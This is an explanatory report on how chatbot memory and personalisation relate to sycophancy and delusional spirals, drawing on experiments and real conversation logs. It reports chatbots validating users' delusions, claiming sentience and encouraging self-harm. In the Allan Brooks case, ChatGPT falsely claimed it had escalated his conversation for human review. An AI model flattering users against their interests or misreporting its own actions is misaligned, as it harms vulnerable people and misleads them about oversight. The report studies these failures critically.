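Most simulated conversations start with no stored text about the user, but a real user's next conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini often starts with some already in the context window. This text may include saved facts and a summary of many past chats. The software may also look up excerpts from old conversations that seem relevant to the new message. Users can also write custom instructions, such as a request for short answers or a blunt tone.

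ChatGPT's memory has moved from saved facts towards summaries. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) explains that the first version, launched in April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and selects what to keep, then built the 2026 version around it. ChatGPT can now remember something a user mentioned only in passing. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, it may also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but the summary leaves some things out.

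Claude saves separate topics as the user chats. Until August 2026, it instead summarised conversations after they ended, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026). Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude remembers the people in a user's life but doesn't store sensitive topics such as health unless the user opts in. A note that the user's friends have abandoned them could count as information about people in the user's life or as a sensitive topic.

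Google says Gemini determines whether custom instructions, past chats or connected apps would help with an answer. Its past-chats setting is on by default, and 9to5Google (2026) reports that the setting began reaching free users outside Europe in February 2026.

### One line about a bad month

Suppose a chatbot stores the line "The user has been low lately and feels overlooked by people" after the evening conversation about Dana. Three weeks later, the user pastes in a cover letter and asks what is wrong with it. The letter is two pages long and never explains why the user wants the job.

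Without the stored line, the chatbot might reply, "It's too long, and it doesn't say why you want this job. Start with that and cut the rest to one page." With it, the reply might be, "This is such a sincere letter, and anyone who reads it properly will see what you have to offer. You could trim it a little if you have the energy."

The second reply is kinder but leaves out the letter's main fault, and that omission could lose the user an interview. The user didn't mention their mood this time and has no obvious way of knowing that it affected the answer. The chatbot could have used the same note well by making both criticisms gently. *PersistBench* (2026) calls this kind of failure memory-induced sycophancy, where a stored belief or trait distorts an answer that should not depend on it.

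### A profile directly before the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much a profile increases unwarranted agreement. They wrote a set of 3,298 messages, or probes, called SycoDrift. Each probe is meant to get a model to agree with a doubtful claim made by one of 953 invented users, whose profiles and chat histories came from a public dataset. The claims concern facts, morals, the user's own work, the user's view of themselves, or the nature of AI. Some probes use flattery or emotional pressure.

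Fourteen models answered the probes under 13 conditions. The researchers fixed all the earlier text in advance and each model wrote only the final reply, so any difference between conditions came from the earlier text. The table shows the main comparisons with a baseline in which the model saw only the probe.

| Text before the probe | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
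| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.3 (no clear effect) |
| The user's profile, then long neutral text | +2.4 |
| The user's profile, then the user's past conversation | +3.5 |
| The user's past conversation only | +1.7 |
| A different person's conversation only | +2.2 |
| Long neutral text only | −1.5 |

Agreement rose most, by 6.97 points, when a one-paragraph profile of the right person came directly before the question. All 14 models agreed more when given the profile, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. For claims about oneself, the category closest to "everyone hates me", the profile raised agreement by about 6 points from a baseline of 30%.

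In the control conditions, someone else's profile had no clear effect on agreement, so the presence of a profile alone does not explain the increase. Length does not explain it either, because 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding questions slightly reduced agreement. But a stranger's conversation raised agreement at least as much as the user's own, and a mixture containing only about 10% personal conversation had roughly the same effect as one containing 50%. Some of the increase therefore seems to come from personal conversation of any kind. The assistant's replies in those conversations were presumably friendlier than its answers to mathematics problems, and the models may have kept the same tone, though the experiment did not test this.

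The profile mattered less when other text came between it and the question. Its own contribution fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 when that text was neutral, and to 1.82 when it was the user's past conversation. If a product places its notes at the start of the context window, they may influence the first reply in a new chat the most, so a user who opens a new chat to get a fresh opinion may not get one.

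These figures come from a stress test, so they can't show how often memory causes unwarranted agreement in daily use. Each probe targeted the person described in the matching profile, which made it a harder test than most real questions. Some profiles also described the person as uncomfortable with disagreement or as valuing support for their views. The profile's effect was slightly stronger for these people, possibly in part because the model was following the preferences in their profile.

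### Agreeing with a user and adopting their outlook

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations from 38 students, who put their everyday questions to GPT-4.1 Mini in one continuous chat for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then tested how this history affected two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy means flattering the user or agreeing with them too readily. Perspective sycophancy means presenting a subject from the user's point of view, perhaps without saying the user is right. For example, a model might describe a news story as a conservative would because the user is one.

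To measure agreement, the researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Five models gave advice on each conflict, and a reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user was at fault. The researchers gave the models no history, a student's whole conversation, or a memory profile summarizing that conversation.

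The memory profile increased agreement by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini, while the whole conversation increased it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. In Llama 4 Scout, the conversation increased agreement by 25 points and the profile had no significant effect. Neither the profile nor the conversation had a significant effect on GPT-5.1, so a memory profile doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

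The short profile had more influence than the conversation it summarises, possibly because it came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. This might also explain why the students' profiles increased agreement even though they had nothing to do with the Reddit disputes, whereas an unrelated profile had almost no effect in SycoDrift. If the instruction is responsible, a company could remove much of the effect by rewording it.

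To test for perspective sycophancy, the students compared explanations of US policy questions that two of the models had written with and without access to the student's conversation. Access to the conversation alone did not significantly change how closely the explanations matched the students' views. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when it had made no inference.

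Something similar could happen with a user's outlook on other people. If a chatbot has learned that a user expects to be let down, it might describe a late reply as a snub without agreeing that everyone hates the user. A test for explicit agreement alone would miss this. Jain and colleagues did not measure tone and leave it to future research.

### What the notes leave out

A memory system has to discard most of a conversation, and what it keeps affects later answers. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can add to a chatbot. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morals. They then asked a related question and supplied either the full earlier chat or a memory system's notes on it.

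The researchers counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it could otherwise answer correctly. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time with the full chat and 18% to 41% of the time with the notes. On scientific and medical questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

Bensal and colleagues attribute the sycophancy to the way these memory systems extract short snippets from what the user said, which keeps the misconception but loses the correction. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was similar whether the assistant had supported the user's moral misconception or criticised it (43.7% and 42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake.

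So a chatbot could soundly reply that Dana's silence doesn't show that everyone hates the user, but a memory system might store only the user's side. A later conversation would then begin with the user's claim but not the chatbot's objection. Accurate notes also influenced the models' answers. When the user had been right about a moral question, models that had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer in 72% to 87% of cases. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have their own memory systems, which may keep more of the assistant's side.

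Notes about a user's circumstances can also distort how a model reads other people's feelings. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin learns of an unexpected promotion, and the right answer is that he feels joy, regardless of who the user is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 91% of the questions correctly with no user profile. Its accuracy fell to 80% when a profile described the user as privileged, and to 77% when it described them as disadvantaged. Profiles significantly changed the results of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. All 15 models are older ones, but the problem is relevant to anyone who asks a chatbot what a friend who has gone quiet might be feeling.

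### Studies over several sessions

None of the 2026 studies that follow real or simulated users over several sessions isolates the effect of memory on emotional tone. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, the study closest in length to long-term use, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. In two-thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The assistant, an open Google model, kept notes throughout.

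After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice came too early, such as long-term plans for someone who still needed calming, compared with 2.3% in comparable calm stretches. The assistant also often left out support that clinicians expected. When the user did not bring up the crisis again, the share of sessions with such an omission ranged from 59% for suicidal thoughts to 83% for anxiety. The most common omissions were failing to follow up and failing to suggest a plan, both of which the memory system was meant to help with. Users who wrote in an upset style got advice in 65% of replies, compared with 69% to 73% for other styles, and got more questions and affirmation instead. Because every simulation used memory, Min and colleagues can't show whether memory caused any of these results.

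Other studies leave the same gap:

- *MEM-STRESS* (2026) compared two stress-management chatbots, each with 30 users, but both used memory.
- *MACBT* (2026) did switch memory on and off, in a system that supports cognitive behavioural therapy. A plain summary of earlier sessions raised its continuity score from 0.87 to 1.48, and more detailed notes helped further. These scores describe the quality of the sessions, not their tone.
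- *MemEmo* (2026) and *ES-MemEval* (2026) test whether a system can recall a user's emotional history and keep track of changes in it.
- *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that an AI companion asked fewer probing questions about some kinds of distress over four weeks. Changes in what users brought to the conversations did not explain the decline, but that does not establish that memory did.

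Researchers could test the effect of memory directly by sending the same messages over twenty sessions to three copies of a chatbot: one with memory of the user, one without memory, and one with notes about a different user. Graders would score warmth and judgement separately. If only the copy with the user's own notes became warmer, its knowledge of the user would be the likely cause. If the copy with a different user's notes warmed just as much, a better explanation would be that personal material in general has this effect.

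### Keeping the benefits

Removing memory altogether would be a poor remedy, because continuity is useful. Someone whose mother has died shouldn't have to explain it again every time they ask for help with the funeral or the house. A note about an earlier crisis could also help a chatbot recognise a new one, as the conversation history helped GPT-5.2 recognise Lee's delusion. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026. Its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and its score for keeping memory accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. None of these figures measures whether ChatGPT becomes less likely to disagree with a user it remembers.

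A mood is also harder to keep up to date than a travel plan. OpenAI's example is a memory that changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". A low mood has no end date like the trip's, and the user may never report that it has lifted. A chatbot would do better to store "The user felt low on 3 March after a breakup" than "The user is lonely", because the dated version allows that the mood may have changed.

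Bensal and colleagues substantially reduced sycophancy by keeping the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes, or by summarising the history instead of extracting snippets. Factual recall stayed the same or improved. This looks like the most promising remedy for emotional conversations, because it would preserve any doubts the chatbot expressed along with the user's fears.

Fang and colleagues used only 500 examples to train two small models to ignore irrelevant profile details. Before training, Gemma 2 was 5.5 points more accurate for privileged profiles than for disadvantaged ones. Afterwards, it was 2.3 points more accurate for disadvantaged profiles, and its overall accuracy had improved. However, both models became worse at following instructions. A model that learns to ignore profiles too thoroughly may also ignore things the user wants it to remember. The tests in *What to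 Admit and How to Present* (2026) allow for this by counting it as a failure when a model overlooks a stored preference it should have used.

Jain and colleagues propose showing users which memories influenced a reply and letting them adjust the degree of personalisation. ChatGPT now lists some of its sources under a reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily delete the notes made from it, so a user who wants the chatbot to forget a bad evening may also have to delete the notes.

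People who want a second opinion on something like the cover letter can turn memory off for a single new chat in Claude, or use an unpersonalised temporary chat in ChatGPT.

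## What logs of real conversations show

Researchers can use simulated users to test how a chatbot might treat someone in distress, but they need records of real conversations to learn how often people confide in one and what it then says to them. Companies can use automated tools to search millions of conversations. Outside researchers have mostly had to rely on logs that users donated, often because they felt a chatbot had harmed them.

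### How common emotional use is

Most users rarely have emotional conversations with ChatGPT, but a few have them very often, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025). This joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined a randomised trial with an analysis of more than 3 million real conversations.

The researchers had a language model classify the private chats so that people wouldn't have to read them. It first checked each conversation for five broad themes, including loneliness and possible dependence on ChatGPT. If it found a theme, it looked for related signs from a list of 20, such as a user asking for support or ChatGPT calling the user "sweetie".

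The main analysis covered only Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers defined heavy users as anyone who had been among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day, and studied the roughly 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English. Most signs appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations for most of these users. The top tenth of users showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth was not always the same people.

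These figures probably overstate emotional use in typed chats. In a separate comparison of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most signs of it were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text.

Phang and colleagues also followed the heavy users for up to three months. For most of those active on at least 14 days, the share of conversations with signs of emotion stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something in the person's life, such as a breakup, caused the rise.

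OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) calculates that 0.07% was about half a million people a week at the time.

OpenAI produced these estimates by writing detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, checking them with clinicians and searching its traffic for matches. Such a search is prone to error when the condition is rare. Suppose 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches six of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 16 people, ten of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially. The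 figure also includes people who were already ill before they used ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how many people the chatbot has harmed.

Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* describes a survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, in which 36% said patients had become dependent on a chatbot and 15% said patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, each of whom may see dozens of patients, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's percentages of users.

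### Agreement in ordinary requests for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers more everyday problems. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier labeled roughly 6% of these as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 12% of the requests were about relationships.

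Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies for sycophancy. It checked whether they showed a willingness to push back, held a position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and were frank. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

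That rate is high, but relationship advice is a small part of what Claude does. The percentages work out to about 1,100 sycophantic relationship conversations, or fewer than 1 in 500 conversations in the filtered sample.

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. When they did, the rate of sycophancy was 18%, compared with 9% when they didn't. Anthropic thinks pressure from the user makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral, which fits the experiments in which models dropped correct answers when users objected. But part of the gap may come from the grading, because one of the four criteria was whether Claude held its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail that one in conversations where the user pushes back.

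A broader study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to a distorted view of reality, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations but were considerably more common in personal areas such as relationships. Some replies emphatically validated users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a grand identity. According to Augustin and colleagues, the study found that users tended to build on beliefs Claude had validated and rarely asked it to test them against reality.

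### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how a conversation goes wrong from one message to the next, which none of these large searches shows. It analyses the logs of 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model is known.

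We can't use this study to estimate how often chatbots cause harm. Some participants answered a call for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study's rates therefore apply only to people whose conversations had already gone badly.

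Many of the conversations began innocently. One person asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another grew attached to a character while writing a screenplay. A third asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into new conversations and kept revising it. Users can therefore carry a persona from one chat to the next even without the product's memory feature. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

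The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses isolation" or "the assistant claims others admire the user". They then used Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted every message, with the three messages before it as context.

To check the results, three people rated each of 560 sample messages. Gemini's labels matched the majority rating for 78% of them, but Gemini flagged too many messages. Half of the sample had been flagged, and the raters rejected about a third of that half. Reliability also varied greatly between codes. In the whole sample, the raters confirmed 13 of 14 flagged claims of sentience and 11 of 12 flagged expressions of romantic interest by the chatbot, but only 4 of 13 messages flagged as giving the user or their ideas grand significance.

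Moore and colleagues report in one part of their paper that more than 70% of chatbot messages show signs of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% do. Both figures are far above Anthropic's 9%, but the two studies used different measures. Moore and colleagues counted single messages, and their category includes summarising what the user said and offering encouragement or reassurance, whether or not it was warranted. So a sound reply telling the user that four days of silence from Dana hurts could count as sycophantic.

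Averaged across participants, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages and explained away contrary evidence in 2.7%. It expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of messages by the same measure, but in more than a fifth when all chatbot messages are counted together. The second figure is higher because some of the heaviest users had many romantic exchanges, and one person's log makes up 31% of the data.

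When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. The baseline is the average over all 19 logs, including those with little or no romance, so part of the increase reflects differences between romantic conversations and the rest. Even so, the chatbots often returned affection when they could have kept a friendly distance.

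Moore and colleagues confirmed by hand that 69 user messages expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbot acknowledged the user's pain more often (66.2% of cases) than it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help (56.4%). It encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9% of cases, but this label was one of the less reliable ones, with raters confirming only 3 of 10 flagged messages.

### What came before the longest conversations

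Moore and colleagues also tested which messages preceded long conversations. For each code, they compared how many messages followed a message with that code and how many followed one without it, at the same relative point in a conversation. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Claims of sentience, exaggerated claims about the chatbot's abilities and talk of the user's grand significance also preceded longer conversations.

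The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but someone who has already spent hours with a chatbot is also more likely to fall for it. The comparison also pooled all the participants instead of comparing each person's romantic chats with their other chats. Among people who had many conversations, individual medians for conversation length ranged from 6 to 196 messages. If those who held long conversations also tended to be romantic, the analysis would find a link even if declarations of love never prolonged a chat. Moore and colleagues say that these topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

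### Allan Brooks and a million words

Over about three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks spent 300 hours in a conversation with ChatGPT of more than a million words. He had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

As Adler recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and other government bodies. Once Brooks believed he had found such weaknesses, warning the government was a reasonable step.

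Adler ran some of the classifiers from the OpenAI and MIT project on the transcripts. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. These percentages come from one sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. It is hard to say how unusual they are without figures from ordinary conversations. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI already had tools that could have flagged this conversation while it was going on.

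Brooks broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then told ChatGPT that the episode needed to be reported to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether this was true, it said his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually raised another. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

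ChatGPT had made all of this up. It can't send a conversation for human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged one, as the company confirmed to Adler. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

ChatGPT made these false promises after the delusion had ended. It now wrote in the language of incident reports instead of cosmic discovery and acknowledged that Brooks had been harmed, but it still told him what he wanted to hear and invented facts to support it. A reader who judged only by tone might have thought it had corrected itself.

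ChatGPT misled another user in the same way as Brooks. Adler describes another distressed man who believed it was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. He was later killed in a confrontation with police that he had provoked.

### Mirroring, personalisation and agreement

Sycophancy alone may not explain why people come to trust a chatbot this much. Augustin and colleagues propose that three behaviours combine in an "amplification spiral".

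The first is linguistic alignment, or copying the way a user writes. One study of 1,319 real conversations with GPT-4o found that the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved gradually towards the model's style. In another reported case, a man panicked when he thought he had lost contact with his AI partner on Gemini, and its usually long replies became as short and urgent as his messages.

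The second is hyperpersonalised generation, in which a chatbot produces new content from a user's own history and ideas. In one case reported in the news, a man asked ChatGPT to search a restaurant receipt for hidden messages. It claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. An agreeable listener might only have said the receipt looked suspicious, but ChatGPT supplied "evidence" that fitted his life.

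The third is sycophancy, which means the chatbot doesn't challenge the resulting story. A chatbot also never gets tired or bored, so the process can continue as long as the user wants. Augustin told the Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times republished, that mirroring and personalisation give people the experience of talking "not to a system, but to someone".

If the proposal is right, mirroring and personalisation, which are not faults in themselves, strengthen the effect of whatever the chatbot says. A company could then reduce the harm by correcting the sycophancy and leaving much of the warmth alone.

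Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis. They note that nobody has established whether closer mirroring makes delusions more likely, and that people with no earlier illness may be vulnerable for different reasons than people with psychosis. They count the 19 logs as support because the chatbots in them often rephrased and extended users' ideas. But the study of those logs had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots mirror and personalise just as much with those users, the two behaviours can't explain why some conversations are harmful and others aren't.

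### Who leads the escalation

Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a typical order of events from the 19-person study. The user presents an unusual idea, and the chatbot affirms it and helps build on it. That would mean the chatbot typically amplifies the user's idea rather than introducing its own.

Mehta and colleagues tested this account on the same 19 people's logs. They assumed that each message endorsing a delusion made later delusional messages more likely, and that this effect faded over time. They then estimated the effect's strength and duration along four paths. Strengths are in log-odds, where an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of a delusional message.

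| Path | Strength of one message at first | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has by far the strongest immediate effect, but that effect fades almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker but is larger after about two turns. By then, either effect would raise the odds of another delusional message by less than a fifth. The chatbot's average influence on the user is somewhat higher, although the margins of error overlap. One likely reason is that the chatbot endorsed delusions more often, in 28.6% of its messages compared with 15.3% of users' messages.

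The clearest result is that the chatbot's own earlier messages, on average, roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. For about a quarter of its messages, the odds rose more than sevenfold. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has set it in motion. They recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply as well as whether it avoids giving one.

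This fits what experiments have found. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced one bad reply with a safer one, later replies improved too. Anthropic tests new models by making them continue conversations in which an older Claude was sycophantic, and compares the task to steering a ship that is already moving. The effect of earlier replies on later ones may also help explain why a second chatbot was useful to Brooks, since Gemini had not written any of the replies that misled him. In the experiment with Lee, a later Gemini model was much less risky without the earlier conversation than with all of it.

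The effect may be smaller than estimated. The statistical model accounted for differences between people but apparently not between conversations. If someone discussed faster-than-light travel in one chat and dinner in another, the chatbot's delusional messages would cluster in the first chat because of its subject, and that clustering could be mistaken for self-influence. The annotator also saw the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, so it might have labelled a borderline message delusional partly because of them. This would make neighbouring messages look more connected than they were.

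The labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. A user may be convinced long before saying so, or may keep playing along with a story after they stop believing it. Chat logs also leave out the rest of a person's life. If someone has stopped sleeping, or has argued with the only friend who doubted their theory, their messages may become more delusional whatever the chatbot says.

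Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which changes come first, not what causes them. An experiment that deliberately drew people into delusions would be unethical. Chandra and colleagues showed that a feedback loop could produce spirals into delusion in theory, and the logs are consistent with this happening in practice.

Existing logs might still offer a better test. ChatGPT's export files keep the alternative branches created when a user asks for a new response, but Moore and colleagues followed only one branch of each conversation. Where a user continued from two different replies to the same message, researchers could compare what that person wrote next. This would not be a true experiment, because users choose when to ask for another reply, but both branches would have the same user and the same conversation up to that point.

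## Experiments with people: what users prefer and what weeks of use do

Chat logs can't show what the same person would have done after talking to a less agreeable chatbot. Experiments come closer, because researchers can assign people to different chatbots at random. These experiments deal with ordinary quarrels and worries, and mostly measure what people feel and intend to do.

The best-known study is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). It first measured how often chatbots take the user's side, then tested how this affects people in a dispute.

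### What "49% more often than humans" means

The researchers gave three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. An LLM judge marked whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The 49% figure compares models with people, so it doesn't mean that 49% of all replies were sycophantic. The underlying results fit a gap in percentage points better than a relative increase, which would raise a human rate of 39% to about 58%. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average seems to have been 48 points higher, at about 87%. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for the community, and a relative increase from zero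 can't be calculated. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as forging a signature. The 49% is roughly the average of 48, 51 and 47.

The rates for the advice requests and the harmful acts also leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so a 47% endorsement rate means that about one in ten of all its replies endorsed the act. That is still a lot of approval for acts such as forgery.

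### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read one reply, which either took their side or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

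The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was, on a seven-point scale, when the chatbot took the participant's side.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
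| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, where people presumably had firmer views. Even there, participants with the agreeable chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise, take the first step or change their behaviour. The researchers did not follow up to see who apologised, but in letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had agreed.

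The experiment that varied tone separated it from agreement more cleanly than most chatbot research does. Replies were either warm and human-sounding or neutral and machine-like, and each style came in an agreeing and a disagreeing version. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The theory of delusional spirals uses a simulated user who learns as much from a cold chatbot as from a warm one, and this result suggests that the simulated user may be more realistic than it looks. But people in the experiment read only one reply about an imaginary quarrel, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for months might respond differently to its tone.

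Participants trusted the writer of the reply more when they believed it was a person rather than an AI, but this belief also made no detectable difference to how much the reply influenced their judgement. That fits the finding that warning banners lower people's trust in a sycophantic chatbot without reliably reducing its influence.

The main weakness of all three experiments is that they compare agreement with disapproval. None included a neutral reply, because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After one conversation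 about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The study measured different outcomes from the ones in *Science*, so both results can be right.

### How this preference could reach training

Training a chatbot on ratings like these could make it more agreeable, since training can amplify a slight preference for agreement. A company could produce the same effect by keeping whichever updates bring more users back. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened. They didn't test it in their experiments, because nobody trained a model on the participants' ratings. The preference datasets that researchers have examined show only a modest preference for agreement, and not in every case.

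Ibrahim and colleagues tested the preference more directly. Five hundred participants had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up from such a user would reflect feeling understood, but a reward model trained on it could easily score the response as good advice.

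### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. One group had no chatbot, and the rest had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The conversations were about situations where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three versions had the same instructions about tone.

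When they wanted advice, people with the sycophantic chatbot came closer than the neutral group to treating it as equal to their friends and family. The gap between the chatbot and friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 points against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. An effect this size is easy to miss in any individual. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

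The researchers suggest that being understood by a chatbot without effort makes ordinary conversation feel like hard work. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them. But several possible long-term harms did not appear. The sycophantic group felt just as understood by other people as the neutral group did and showed no less intellectual humility, and the three kinds of chatbot did not affect emotional wellbeing differently.

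It is also unclear how much of the effect came from unwarranted agreement. The researchers made the neutral chatbot by having a second model remove validating language from its replies. This may well have removed warranted sympathy too, such as "Four days of silence from a close friend hurts". Some participants may have felt less understood by the neutral chatbot simply because it was less kind.

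People felt more understood by their chatbot as the weeks went on, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

### Four weeks of friendliness

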